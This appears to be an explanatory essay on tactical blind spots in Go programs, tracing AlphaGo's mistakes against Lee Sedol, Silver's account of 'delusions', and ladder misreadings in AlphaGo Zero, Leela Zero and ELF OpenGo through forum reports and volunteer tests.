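This works best for threats that the program's own networks and rollouts sometimes answer wrongly, and less well for a move like C4 (move 97), where White's reply at C5 was obvious. A policy network trained on human games should have given C5 a high prior, and the search should soon have sent nearly all its playouts there. The rollouts may still have made C4 look somewhat better than it was, because the policy that chose their moves was much weaker.

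The horizon effect, familiar from chess programs, could also have added to the problem. A program that finds a loss within its search depth may play a forcing exchange that pushes the loss beyond that depth. It then rates the position as better although the loss is still coming, and the exchange itself may do damage. AlphaGo's value network made this less of a danger than in old chess programs, but a network that had already failed to recognise White's breakout might have failed again when the breakout was a few moves further away. The repeated extensions of the trapped group along the ninth line look like this kind of delay, though nobody outside DeepMind could check without the search data.

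Not all of AlphaGo's late moves fit these explanations. Some observers saw no hidden threat in move 101 at T9 and thought it was just a bad move. Near the end, at P14 and O11, the program used up its own ko threats, which players normally save because the opponent has to answer them during a ko. Wasting them doesn't improve the chance of winning, even against a weak opponent.

AlphaGo seems to have still had something to lose when it played the bad moves from 87 to 101. If the reported threshold for resigning is right, its estimate of its chance of winning must have stayed above 20% until shortly before it resigned after move 180. An's view that the losing move came at 105 also suggests that the game was not yet lost. The earlier bad moves may therefore have wasted a position that AlphaGo could still have fought for. Maximising the chance of winning explains why the program was willing to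 lose by more points, but it would have chosen moves that lowered that chance only if its evaluations were also wrong.

Gu and Ormerod reasonably based their explanations on how this kind of program usually behaves when it is losing, but as outsiders they had no record of what AlphaGo's search had calculated.

### The mistake in Game 5

Two days later, in Game 5, AlphaGo's move 48 also looked like a tactical oversight. It began a series of exchanges that ended at move 58 with the loss of a white group. In Google's match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Michael Redmond says the move looked like a mistake similar to the one in the middle of the board in Game 4.

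Redmond suspected that AlphaGo had missed the tombstone squeeze, in which a player sacrifices two stones near the edge. The opponent loses liberties by capturing them, and the player then captures a larger group. A program that hasn't learned the pattern has to work it out move by move, starting with a sacrifice that looks like a loss. If Redmond was right, the missed sequence resembles what Ormerod described in Game 4, a narrow line of play that looks discouraging at first but ends decisively.

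Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* described the game as a big early mistake followed by a recovery. But there was nothing to recover from by AlphaGo's own estimate of the position, which had barely changed when the group died.

A steady estimate isn't enough to show that AlphaGo judged the position correctly, because its estimate was also steady in Game 4 while its position was getting much worse. The later estimates are more useful evidence. In Game 5 no sudden drop followed, and the estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to 84% at move 90. Fan also found a concrete reason for the favorable estimate. White's move 60, in another part of the board, would normally have failed, but Black could no longer refute it without letting White revive the dead stones.

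Fan still called the exchange foolish from the point of view of a person looking for the best move, and he thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to decide the game immediately. He also held Lee partly responsible for what followed. At move 79 Lee turned back to secure his group instead of extending into the centre, and Fan believed he would have extended in about nine games out of ten. AlphaGo's own analysis of the extension left the result uncertain. The win therefore shows that the mistake was survivable, but it doesn't prove that the program's estimate was right at the time.

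Two doubtful moves in separate games could come from the same weakness or be unrelated errors. Finding out would have required testing AlphaGo on many similar positions to see whether it misjudged them too. Outsiders couldn't do that because they had only the game records, and DeepMind kept the program.

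## What DeepMind changed, and what AlphaGo Zero learned late

On 29 June 2016, Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, told the Computers and Games conference in Leiden that DeepMind had repaired the weakness behind the Game 4 loss. In an earlier mailing-list post, reproduced in the forum thread *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, he had said he would report the "status and conclusion" of the team's investigation. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) confirms that he gave the lecture, but covers only his account of why AlphaGo was so strong.

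### The repair

Users of Life in 19x19 recorded what Huang said about Game 4. According to wineandgolover, who hadn't attended, AlphaGo now found the correct reply in the same position. In the same thread, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, yoyoma watched the video and copied out the slide, which listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the search tree, and the other was a weakness of the value network, with too few similar positions in its training set. The slide ended, "Anyway, the problem is fixed in the latest version!"

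After three months, and with access to the search data, Huang gave much the same explanations that outsiders had proposed and didn't choose between them. Both explanations may be true. yoyoma gathered that the team had mostly trained the program more, until it played the position correctly.

Huang knew the program as well as anyone, and there is little reason to doubt that the new version answered move 78 properly. But success in one position is weak evidence that DeepMind had fixed the underlying weakness. If the value network had seen too few positions of this kind, further self-play may have supplied more of them and improved the program's play in all such positions. The program could also have learned to prefer the right move on this board while still misjudging similar fights elsewhere. To tell which had happened, the team would have had to test variations, such as the same fight with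 one stone moved, and DeepMind published no such test. Someone in the audience asked Huang how many more holes like the one in Game 4 the network had, but yoyoma's notes don't include an answer.

wineandgolover thought the repair made a current rumour more believable, that the new AlphaGo could give a four-stone handicap to the version that had played Lee. yoyoma traced the rumour to a graph in Huang's talk, which compared the Lee version with the one that had beaten Fan Hui. Huang had said nothing about how strong the newest version was.

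### Silver's "delusions"

David Silver gave a fuller account on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2020. He said the team had known about the problem before the match and called it a "delusion", a hole in AlphaGo's knowledge that kept it from fully understanding the position for tens of moves. He said this happened in about one game in five. AlphaGo otherwise seemed to play far beyond any human level, but its play fell far below that level during a delusion.

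Just before the match, each team member held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win. Silver held up four, and says he based this on the rate of delusions. If every delusion loses AlphaGo the game and delusions occur independently, a rate of one in five games gives a 41% chance of exactly one loss in five games. AlphaGo would win all five 33% of the time and lose the match about 6% of the time.

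Silver didn't explain how the team had counted delusions. A program can't flag its own delusions, because its estimate stays confident while one lasts. Someone has to notice the error when a strong player or another program disagrees with the estimate, or when the estimate later collapses. DeepMind had a strong player in Fan Hui, who helped evaluate the program after losing to it. MIT Technology Review's review of the documentary *AlphaGo* describes the team anxiously trying to diagnose rare flaws before the match in Seoul.

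Silver's rate also doesn't show how many kinds of position were involved. It could come from a single blind spot that appeared in one game in five, or from hundreds of rarer ones. A single blind spot would be much easier for an opponent to learn and for the team to fix.

Lee tested AlphaGo on at least one known weakness of Go programs. In Game 3, when he was already losing, he started a fight with a double ko, two repeating captures at once. According to Silver, no earlier program had been able to handle these correctly, and the team wondered whether AlphaGo would fail too. AlphaGo played the position perfectly, a day before its delusion in Game 4.

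In Game 5, the team was convinced that AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion, and realised only in the last few moves that its estimate had been right. Silver concluded that designers have to trust a system once it judges better than they do. Game 4 makes that hard to accept as a general rule, because AlphaGo was confident in that game too, and trusting it would have been a mistake. Its developers had no reliable way to tell the two cases apart during play.

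### More training as the cure

Silver traced the errors to several sources, including the human games, the search and the learning algorithm. Doggers quotes him in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* as saying that the way to correct delusions was "to have more iterations of reinforcement learning". When the program rates a position as winning and then loses from it, the result shows that the evaluation was wrong, and the program corrects it through training.

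The Lee version had already gone some way in this direction. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, reports that the Lee version's value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, rather than only from games between policy networks, as in the 2016 paper. The team repeated this step several times, so the training games were better than one would expect from the published method, but the Lee version still had delusions in one game out of five.

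Fridman asked whether correcting one error might create another. Silver agreed that it does, but said that progress in a two-player game still leads towards perfect play if the system has enough capacity, for example a table with an entry for every position. That is true of a table, but a neural network has far fewer parameters than Go has positions. It has to judge most positions by their resemblance to others, so a change that improves its judgment of one kind of position can worsen its judgment of another.

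The remedy also works only on errors that make the program lose training games. If the program never finds the winning move when playing White, Black keeps winning and training reinforces the wrong evaluation. This may have happened with the value network before Game 4. Random variation in the training games helps, but it is unlikely to produce a long sequence of exact moves.

Silver made a testable prediction that AlphaZero, the later program that also plays chess, would beat its present version 100–0 if someone ran it with much more computing power, and that the same would happen again a few years later. Even if he is right, those matches would only test strength, and both versions could still misjudge the same rare position.

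### Sixty wins online and three in Wuzhen

On 29 December 2016, the next version of AlphaGo secretly began playing professionals on the Tygem server, using an account called Magister that was soon renamed Master. It had won all 60 of its games by the time DeepMind confirmed its identity on 4 January. Its opponents included most of the world's best players, and it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, three times. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person who could beat it.

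Ke Jie lost a formal match to AlphaGo Master 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He lost the first game by half a point and resigned the other two. AlphaGo readily gave up points to make a win safer, so the half-point margin doesn't show that the first game was close. DeepMind said Master was three handicap stones stronger than the version that had played Lee.

Sixty wins in a row are strong evidence that delusions had become rarer, or at least less damaging. A program that lost one game in five would win 60 games in a row about once in 650,000 attempts, and one that lost one game in twenty would do so less than 5% of the time. Master's true loss rate against these opponents, under these conditions, was therefore probably below 5%.

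But the conditions favoured Master. All but one of the online games were fast, with overtime periods of 20 or 30 seconds, and Lee had needed far longer than that to work out how to win Game 4. The games in Wuzhen gave the players enough time to think, but there were only three, and a program with the old rate of delusions would still have won all three about half the time.

The opponents also mostly played normal Go, because they wanted to win and had been trained to do so by making good moves. An opponent who is looking for a blind spot may make moves that are bad against anyone else, and needs many games to find out which of them work. Suppose Master had a blind spot that always made it lose, but that came up in only one normal game in a thousand. The chance of seeing it at least once in 63 games would be about 6%, but someone who had learned to reach it in half of their games would beat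 Master half the time.

Outsiders had no chance to search for blind spots themselves. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match and released 50 of its self-play games. In December 2017 it added a teaching tool with Master's estimates for about 6,000 openings, each based on 10 million playouts. The tool covered only those openings, so people couldn't set up a ladder or a fight like the one in Game 4 and see what Master would play.

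### What AlphaGo Zero left out

By then DeepMind had a stronger program that learned without human games. Silver says he had the idea on his honeymoon, before the match with Lee, but the team was too busy preparing to try it. At Leiden, Huang told a questioner that the team hadn't yet trained a network that way. Silver had thought the odds were about even that such a program could match the existing one. He had always regarded the human games as a practical shortcut, and he wanted a method that would work in fields without expert records.

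AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with a network that knew nothing and played at random. It then repeated a cycle.

1. The program plays games against itself, running 1,600 playouts before each move.
2. Training adjusts the network's priors towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. Since search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, the network learns to suggest them straight away.
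3. Training also adjusts the network's estimate of the winning chances towards the actual result of the game.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

DeepMind removed the fast rollouts, so the network alone evaluated each new position. It also removed the hand-made inputs, replacing the 48 grids described in the 2016 paper with 17. Sixteen showed where each side's stones stood now and on the seven previous turns, and the last showed whose turn it was. Zero needed the earlier positions because the rules forbid some repetitions. It had to work out liberties, captures and ladders from the stones.

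| | Version that played Lee | Master | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Human games | Human games | Random play |
| Inputs | Hand-made, including ladders | Hand-made, including ladders | Stones, recent history, side to move |
| Fast rollouts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networks | Separate policy and value networks | One network, two outputs | One network, two outputs |
| Results | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 60–0 online, 3–0 against Ke Jie | 100–0 against the Lee version, 89–11 against Master |

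After three days of training and 4.9 million games, Zero beat the Lee version 100–0 under the same time limits as in Seoul. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent ran on 48. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11.

The table shows that Master won its 63 games against professionals while still using the human games, the rollouts and the ladder inputs, so removing them can't be what ended the losses to people. Master shared Zero's training method and newer network design. In tests on the same training data, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gained over 600 Elo points from a deeper design and about 600 more from merging the two networks, so it is hard to say how much of Master's reliability came from the extra reinforcement learning that Silver credits.

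The 100–0 result has the same limit as Master's record. In addition, the Lee version played its usual moves and didn't adapt as it lost, so later games were no better than the first at exposing Zero's weaknesses. But the Lee version still had its ladder inputs, so it should have been able to take advantage if Zero had often misread ladders in ordinary play. By the end of the three days, Zero was probably reading most of the ladders that came up, or avoiding them.

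### Ladders came late

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after three hours of training, Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. It rediscovered the corner sequences that professionals play, then dropped some of them for sequences of its own. Zero understood ladders only much later in its training, which surprised the team because ladders are among the first things a person learns about Go.

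People learn ladders early partly because a teacher shows them the pattern. The older AlphaGo got similar help from the conventional program that filled its two ladder grids, while Zero had only the results of its own games to learn from.

The network learns very little about long ladders from those results at first. Suppose a ladder takes 30 more moves to play out, and the network gives the right move a prior of 0.5 each time. If playouts followed the priors, about one in a billion would reach the end, and Zero ran 1,600. At a prior of 0.9, about 4% would get there. The search can read a long ladder only once the network gives every step a high prior, but the network learns its priors from earlier searches. This is simplified, since the search also shifts playouts towards moves that do well, but it suggests why Zero would learn short ladders first and long ones much later. In the meantime,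 a weak program chasing a group across the board will often let it escape by mistake, and the network learns from the result that running is worth trying.

Silver's remedy thus seems to have worked for ladders, given enough games, though how many it took is unknown. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues don't report a test of ladder reading or say when the program mastered it, and "understood" could mean getting anything from most ladders to all of them right.

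The missing date matters because Zero overtook the Lee version after 36 hours of its 72-hour run. If Zero learned ladders after that point, then for a time it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol while still misreading a capture that beginners learn. Only DeepMind could have checked, because it released neither the trained network nor the intermediate versions. Others had to rebuild the program from the paper, usually with far less computing power, and the volunteers who did so soon had trouble with ladders.

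## Ladders in Leela Zero, 2017 to 2020

Leela Zero was the best known of these volunteer projects. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, published its code in late 2017 and describes it on the project page as a fairly faithful reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. It lacked only a trained network, because DeepMind had not released its own. Pascutto estimated that recomputing one on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to share the work. Each volunteer's computer ran self-play games in the background, at 1,600 playouts a move, and sent them to a central server. Other games tested newly trained networks against the current one, and a new network that did well enough replaced it.

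As in AlphaGo Zero, nothing in the network's input marked ladders or counted liberties.

The project started with a 5-block network, much smaller than DeepMind's, which had 20 or 40 blocks. A small network produces games faster, and a bug wastes less time. One bug had badly slowed the first 800,000 games, according to a user named Aram in the Life in 19x19 thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018). The project moved to 6 blocks in late January 2018, and later to 10, 15, 20 and 40. It numbered each new best network, so a higher number means a later and usually stronger network.

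By January 2018, one of Leela Zero's small networks had reached a 4-dan amateur rank on the Fox server after more than 200 games against people. Uberdude, a British 4-dan, thought the program was closer to 1 dan.

### What users reported

Leela Zero's trouble with ladders appeared while its network still had 5 blocks. In early January 2018, Aram pointed to a match game in which Leela Zero seemed to have played a ladder breaker far from the ladder. Vesa, a 5-dan amateur, replied that the stone didn't break the ladder. Uberdude suspected that the networks had learned to place a stone in a ladder's path without reading whether it worked. On 9 January, he posted a game from OGS, an online Go server, in which Leela Zero had trouble with a ladder against a human.

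The complaints continued as the networks grew. On 4 August 2018, the user chut wrote in *Deep learning and ladder blindness* that a common corner sequence made it very easy to mislead Leela Zero into a bad ladder. chut didn't name the network, but xela, an Australian 3-dan amateur who later tested several networks, recalled that many such complaints came around the time Leela Zero moved from 15 blocks to 20. In another thread, *On the accuracy of winrates*, chut posted a game in which Leela Zero tried to escape from a ladder and failed. It was running on a phone at 10 seconds a move, so it had very few playouts.

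Uberdude later reported a "ladder delusion" in network 195, the first he had seen in a long time. The program had about 3,000 playouts a move in this fast game, but needed 11,000 to find that the ladder failed. In February 2020, xela, in *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude*, found that White could have made the ladder work by cutting at G2, in the corner the chase was heading for. The atari that Uberdude had called a mistake was therefore a good move for a player who saw the cut. In the game, White gave atari and then abandoned the chase when Black ran, which left Black ahead by KataGo's estimate. Network 258, with 40 blocks, took about 10,000 playouts to find G2.

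Complaints about ladders continued with the 40-block networks. In the OGS forum's *Leela Zero progress thread*, one user asked whether Leela Zero was now securely superhuman. Another thought it mostly was, but wrote that ladders sometimes "still ruin the day even for the 40b networks".

These reports can't establish an error rate, because people post the games that went wrong, and several of the games were fast or ran on weak hardware. But they show that Leela Zero kept misreading ladders even as it became much stronger.

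### How far a network's layers reach

Many users first blamed the size of the network. Its main layers are convolutions, which compute a new value for each point from the 3-by-3 square around it. One layer therefore carries information one point in any direction, including diagonally. The network has one such layer at the start and two in each block, so with b blocks the reach in points is

```
reach = 1 + 2b
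```

This gives 11 points for 5 blocks, 13 for 6, 21 for 10, 41 for 20 and 81 for 40. The star points in opposite corners are 12 diagonal steps apart, about the distance a network has to cover to judge a long ladder. David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, made this calculation in *Leela Zero Stuck* under the username lightvector. He assumed the network had 6 blocks and found the reach barely sufficient. Another user, yoyoma, corrected the number of blocks to 5, which left the reach one point short.

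Pascutto had answered the same question in issue 514 on the project's site, where someone asked whether the network could only use information from within five stones. He said its range was much longer. Information from two stones 22 points apart can be combined in the middle of the board after 11 layers. The network's two outputs also end in fully connected layers, where every result can use information from every point on the board.

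This helps the value estimate more than the priors. The value output is a single number for the whole board, so it can use information about the ladder from anywhere on the board, whereas a prior applies to one particular move. In a 5-block network, the convolutions can't carry information about a stone 12 points away back to the corner where the ladder starts, so the fully connected layer has to do it. lightvector doubted that this layer helped much with ladders, because the layer that produces the priors receives only two numbers for each point.

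Reach is also only an upper limit. To judge a ladder without search, a network has to work out which stone comes first along each of several neighbouring diagonals and then combine the results, and each intermediate step uses up layers. yoyoma pointed out that counting the liberties of a long group is difficult for the same reason, since the network has to pass the count along the whole chain. Users found such errors. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), a later study of Leela Zero, refers to the project's issue 877, which collected positions where the program couldn't tell that a large group was in atari.

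lightvector had also tried training networks on ladders directly. A network that learned to predict professionals' next moves didn't learn to solve long ladders. When he trained it instead to mark every stone in an atari it couldn't escape, it did learn them, over distances close to the limit set by its layers. That network received liberty counts as input, which Leela Zero's did not, so its task was easier. Still, the experiment suggests that a network with enough layers may fail to learn ladders because its training gives it too little reason to.

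### When both sides make the same mistake

After the OGS game, a user called moha was surprised that Leela Zero hadn't learned to avoid ladders it couldn't read. Another user, Bill Spight, suggested in *Leela Zero Stuck* that self-play was the obstacle, because two players who share a blind spot can't easily learn from each other to overcome it.

In self-play, the same network chooses moves for both sides. If White starts a ladder that doesn't work and the network wrongly rates it as working, Black leaves the stone in atari and plays elsewhere. White captures the stone and gains an advantage. Training on the result then reinforces White's decision to start the ladder, although Black could have refuted it by running. The network can learn that the ladder fails only from games in which Black keeps running until reaching the ladder breaker.

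Random noise in the training games sometimes makes Black run anyway. But kwhyte, a weaker player in the same thread, noted that it is unclear what the network would learn from such games. A side that abandons a ladder a third of the way across the board usually loses badly, so the network could learn either to avoid unclear ladders or to finish any ladder it has begun. kwhyte expected it to treat every unclear ladder as working at first, because running from a ladder that works loses more than chasing in one that doesn't.

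Uberdude's recollection fits this. Around network 157, he wrote, Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. The same training method could therefore produce opposite errors, which kwhyte's argument can't fully explain. moha remembered Leela Zero alternating between the two tendencies, perhaps depending on whether its recent training games contained more ladder wins or losses. He also blamed the matches used to choose new networks. The server stopped a match early if one side got well ahead, so quick wins, such as those from early ladders, could count for more than slow ones. moha gave no data for either claim.

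Shared errors slow learning but don't prevent it. AlphaGo Zero also learned only from playing itself, and it still learned ladders, though late in its training.

### When low priors cut the reading short

A network doesn't have to judge every ladder correctly if the search can check its suggestions. In July 2018, moha argued in *Deep learning and ladder blindness* that giving every ladder a high prior could work well, because the search would try each one and reject those that failed. But this helps only with ladders that start at or near the current position. A ladder that might arise six moves later gets few playouts, often too few to follow it across the board.

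The search can also find a refutation too late. In moha's example, the search estimates a 70% winning chance for move A and 65% for move B, then finds a reply that cuts A's true chance to 30%. Suppose A has had 3,000 playouts and B has had 1,000. If every further playout through A returns 30%, A needs about 430 more before its average falls to 65%. B then needs over 2,400 more playouts to overtake A in visits. If time runs out first, the program plays A despite having found the refutation.

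Both problems get worse when the network assigns most of the probability to a few moves. Such a narrow policy usually makes a program stronger because the search spends less time on bad moves, but the search may also spend too little time on the one move that refutes a ladder.

### Seven networks and one ladder

In *How LZ reads out ladders* (March 2020), xela tested these explanations with a modified version of the program that recorded how it spent its playouts. The test used seven networks, from number 45 with 5 blocks to number 258 with 40. Each network searched four positions for 2,000 playouts, close to the 1,600 used in training.

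All four positions came from the same corner. Black is X and White is O, as before, but here White does the chasing.

```
 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 5   .  .  X  O  O  b  .  .
 4   .  .  X  X  O  X  a  .
 3   .  .  .  O  X  O  .  .
 2   .  .  .  X  X  O  .  .
 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
     A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H
```

White can play a (G4) to put Black's stone at F4 in atari, and Black can then run with b (F5). In one version, White has stones at P17 and R16 in the opposite corner, and the ladder works. In the other, Black has stones at Q16 and R17, and the Q16 stone breaks the ladder. xela tested each version with White to move, and again with Black to move after G4. White should play G4 if the ladder works and avoid it if the ladder is broken.

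| Network | Blocks | Prior of G4, ladder works | Prior of G4, ladder broken | Playouts on G4, ladder broken | Move chosen, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (wrong) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (wrong) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (wrong) |
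| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

The first six networks gave G4 almost the same prior whether or not the ladder worked. Their priors reflected the shape in the corner and apparently did not depend on the stone that decided the result. Any of these networks that avoided the mistake had to do so through search.

Networks 57 and 91 read the ladder out, found that Black escaped, and switched to another move. Network 57 needed a little over 500 playouts to rate C3 above G4. Three later networks with two to four times as many blocks got the same position wrong.

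The reach of the layers can't explain this result. G4 is 12 rows below the ladder breaker at Q16, so information has to travel 12 points. Network 57's convolutions reach only 11 points, yet it found the right answer. Networks 116, 157 and 173, with reaches of 21, 31 and 41, all failed.

Reading probably contributed little to network 45's correct choice in the broken ladder. The network also chose C3 in the working ladder, where C3 was a mistake, because it tried to play the ladder out and kept giving atari from the wrong side. By then the project had trained on about one and a half million games, and xela thought the network could challenge dan-level amateurs. More search barely helped. After a million playouts, 967,909 of them on C3 and 13,831 on G4, the network still rated C3 slightly higher.

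### Why network 116 stopped reading

In the broken ladder, network 116's search predicted that Black would ignore G4. The network gave a prior of 40% to invading the lower right corner and 31% to invading the upper left. Running at F5 came third, at 6%, and received 34 of the 1,852 playouts that went through G4.

Those 34 playouts followed the chase for 20 moves, to about the centre of the board, and went no further. At that point the network gave White a 79% chance of winning, although Black was on course to escape. Poor results for Black made F5 look like a bad reply, so the search spent nearly all its other playouts on the invasions.

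Even if every playout had followed the ladder, 34 would have been too few to finish the chase. When the ladder is played out on a board, Black reaches the ladder breaker on the 41st move, counting both sides' moves from F5. Each playout adds only one new position, so 34 playouts can go at most 34 moves deep. The network would have had to recognise the escape before it was complete, or give F5 a higher prior so that the search gave it more playouts.

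The smaller networks weren't much better at recognising the result early. In the working ladder, network 91 still gave Black a 69% chance of winning when White was one move from finishing the capture, and it switched to 100% for White once that move was on the board. But its search had followed the chase far enough to correct the poor estimate, while network 116, whose estimate was also poor, stopped searching too soon.

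The priors for running help explain the difference. With the working ladder and Black to move, where running at F5 is a mistake, networks 57 and 91 gave F5 priors of 31% and 59%. Network 116 gave it 19%, and networks 157 and 173 gave it 1% and 5%. The later networks had learned that running from a ladder is usually bad, so they used fewer playouts whenever the ladder worked. Network 116 seems to have applied this too broadly, since its prior for running was even lower in the broken ladder, where running was the only good move.

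These numbers also fit Spight's account of self-play. White's search chose the broken ladder because the same network rarely tried to escape when choosing Black's moves. In his summary, xela lists the blind spot for both broken positions, with White to move and with Black to move, but gives detailed figures only for White. If the three networks also failed as Black, White would have started this ladder in self-play and Black would have let it succeed.

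### The 40-block network, and 1.3 million playouts

Network 258 was the only one whose priors changed with the ladder. It gave G4 a prior of 97% when the ladder worked and 3% when it didn't. When the ladder was broken, it used 4 playouts on G4 and 1,780 on H3, probably the best move. When the ladder worked and Black was to move, it never tried F5. xela asked whether moving to a bigger network might have been enough to solve the problem, but warned that it would take many more positions to be sure.

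The test can't settle that, because a single amateur ran it on one ladder shape and nobody repeated it. Network 258 also came much later in training than 173, so the improvement may have come from more games as well as more blocks. The two versions of the position differed in more than the ladder breaker, since the stones in the other three corners all changed colour. Uberdude suggested that the network might merely have learned that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black. He proposed moving the stones one point at a time until they no longer broke the ladder, to see whether the network's output changed. xela liked the idea but had posted no result when the thread ended on 5 March.

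*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identifies a very small set of components in Leela Zero's network that cause its judgment of ladders. So at least one version had learned something specific about ladders, which is some evidence that it had a real ability to judge them, though a network with such a mechanism can still misjudge some positions.

ez4u, a 6-dan amateur in Tokyo, had found one within hours of xela's first post. He used network 266, then the newest, and the position where the ladder works. White plays G4, and Black plays a ladder breaker at P15 in the opposite corner. Black is now threatening to run at F5. White can remove the threat by capturing the stone at once, but after some hesitation the search settled on Q14, a local reply to the ladder breaker that doesn't repair the ladder.

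ez4u left the program running over dinner and some Sunday night television, and it reached 1.3 million playouts. Q14 was still its choice. Only three of the playouts after Q14 had tried F5. When he put F5 on the board himself, the search began to read the ladder, and White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 playouts.

The selection rule gives a rough estimate of F5's prior. Suppose a million playouts went through Q14, F5 trailed Black's top reply by 0.1 in Q, and c was 1.5, the value ELF OpenGo used. The search would then try F5 exactly three times if its prior was between 2 and 3 in 10,000. The gap and the constant are assumptions, and a larger gap would mean a larger prior. But on these numbers, the network gave F5 about the same probability as AlphaGo gave Lee's move 78.

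Unlike AlphaGo, which kept misjudging the position after the wedge was played, network 266 corrected its estimate soon after F5 appeared, so the main fault was the low prior on F5. When the ladder worked, ignoring F5 saved a great deal of search time. The ladder breaker made F5 a strong move, but the prior stayed too low for the search to detect this.

An opponent could have exploited this with a standard tactic, playing a ladder breaker that also threatens something nearby. People learn to check the ladder before they answer such a move. But ez4u's example is a single position, and he placed the ladder breaker by hand, so it doesn't show how often network 266 would have made the same mistake in a game.

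Some users proposed adding a routine to read every ladder to the end. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, Tryss objected that it would have to run at every atari in the search, and that the lost time might weaken the program more than the routine strengthened it. Restoring the two ladder grids from the first AlphaGo would have avoided much of that problem, since the network could have learned when to use them. Another user, dfan, expected the grids to make the programs stronger. He thought the Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo projects had left them out partly to test whether others could reproduce DeepMind's result, and adding ladder knowledge by hand would have spoiled that test.

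## ELF OpenGo: ladder errors in a program that beat professionals 20–0

Facebook's AI researchers tested ELF OpenGo, their open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero, on a fixed set of ladders throughout its training. Leela Zero's users had collected many misread ladders but hadn't tracked a program this way. Tian's slides on the project, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, list how DeepMind solved the ladder problem as one of the questions its papers had left open.

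Facebook's team had about 2,000 graphics chips. It released the 20 million self-play games from the main training run and 1,500 networks saved during it, so outsiders could look for weaknesses (Facebook, 2019). DeepMind never allowed this with AlphaGo.

The 20–0 record and the ladder errors come from two different networks. Tian and colleagues beat the professionals with a prototype, then trained a new network from scratch and tracked how well it read ladders as it learned.

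| | Prototype | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | By April 2018 | From scratch, after the prototype |
| Size | 20 blocks, 224 filters per layer | 20 blocks, 256 filters per layer |
| Repeatable training | No, the team changed the code midway | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Opponents | Professionals and Leela Zero | The prototype |
| Role in the ladder test | Its games supplied the positions | The team tested it throughout training |

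The second training run took 16 days and 1.5 million steps, each using about 2,000 positions. Tian and colleagues chose the network from step 1.29 million as the final version and rated it about 150 Elo points above the prototype. The final version never played the professionals, so the claim that it is superhuman rests on its results against the prototype.

### The matches

Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, each played five games against ELF OpenGo and lost them all. The program took 50 seconds a move on a single graphics chip, enough for about 80,000 playouts, and did not search during its opponents' turns. The professionals had no time limit. Most games lasted three or four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning.

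These conditions were much more favorable to the human players than those of the fast online games in which AlphaGo Master won 60 in a row. However, the 20–0 score combines results from at least two versions of the program. PyTorch's *Releases*, the project's download page, notes that the first two games used a weaker early network with 20,000 playouts a move. Tian's slides report 27 wins and no losses against Taiwanese professionals with only 2,000 playouts a move.

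ELF OpenGo's first published result against Leela Zero was 200–0. Tian and Zitnick (2018) corrected it a day later in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, because a set-up error had given Leela Zero less time than they intended. With 50 seconds a move for both programs, ELF OpenGo won 198 games and lost 2. It won the full set of games from 3 May 2018 by 980–18, which put it about 700 Elo points above Leela Zero's 15-block network from the week before.

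Uberdude, in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, found that one of Leela Zero's 18 wins came from a ladder that ELF OpenGo had misread. He thought Leela Zero was better at ladders, although ELF OpenGo was much stronger overall. He hadn't counted errors, so this is only an impression. Even if ladders caused all 18 of ELF OpenGo's losses, they made it lose fewer than two games in a hundred against this opponent. An opponent without ladder problems of its own might have won more.

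### The ladder test

Tian and colleagues had entered the prototype on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. They collected 100 of its games that contained ladders and took the decisive position from each. They rotated and reflected each one to make eight versions, for 800 positions in all. As the new network trained, they tested it on these positions with 1,600 playouts a move, the number used in self-play, and again with 6,400.

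The ELF OpenGo researchers measured how often the network made "mistake moves", but they don't define the term in their appendix on the dataset. Presumably it means chasing in a ladder that fails or running from one that works. They plot the rates as curves on a scale marked from 0 to 60%, but their text gives only the direction, not the numbers.

The mistake rate fluctuated considerably during training. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, stayed the same. The team cut the learning rate tenfold after 500,000 steps and again after a million, and each time the network got worse at ladders before it recovered.

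Tian and colleagues don't explain these setbacks. They restarted the training system each time they cut the learning rate, so either the restart or the lower rate could be responsible. Either way, the network could lose some of its ability to handle ladders after learning it. Its overall strength also varied widely but tended to rise, and it caught up with the prototype at around a million steps.

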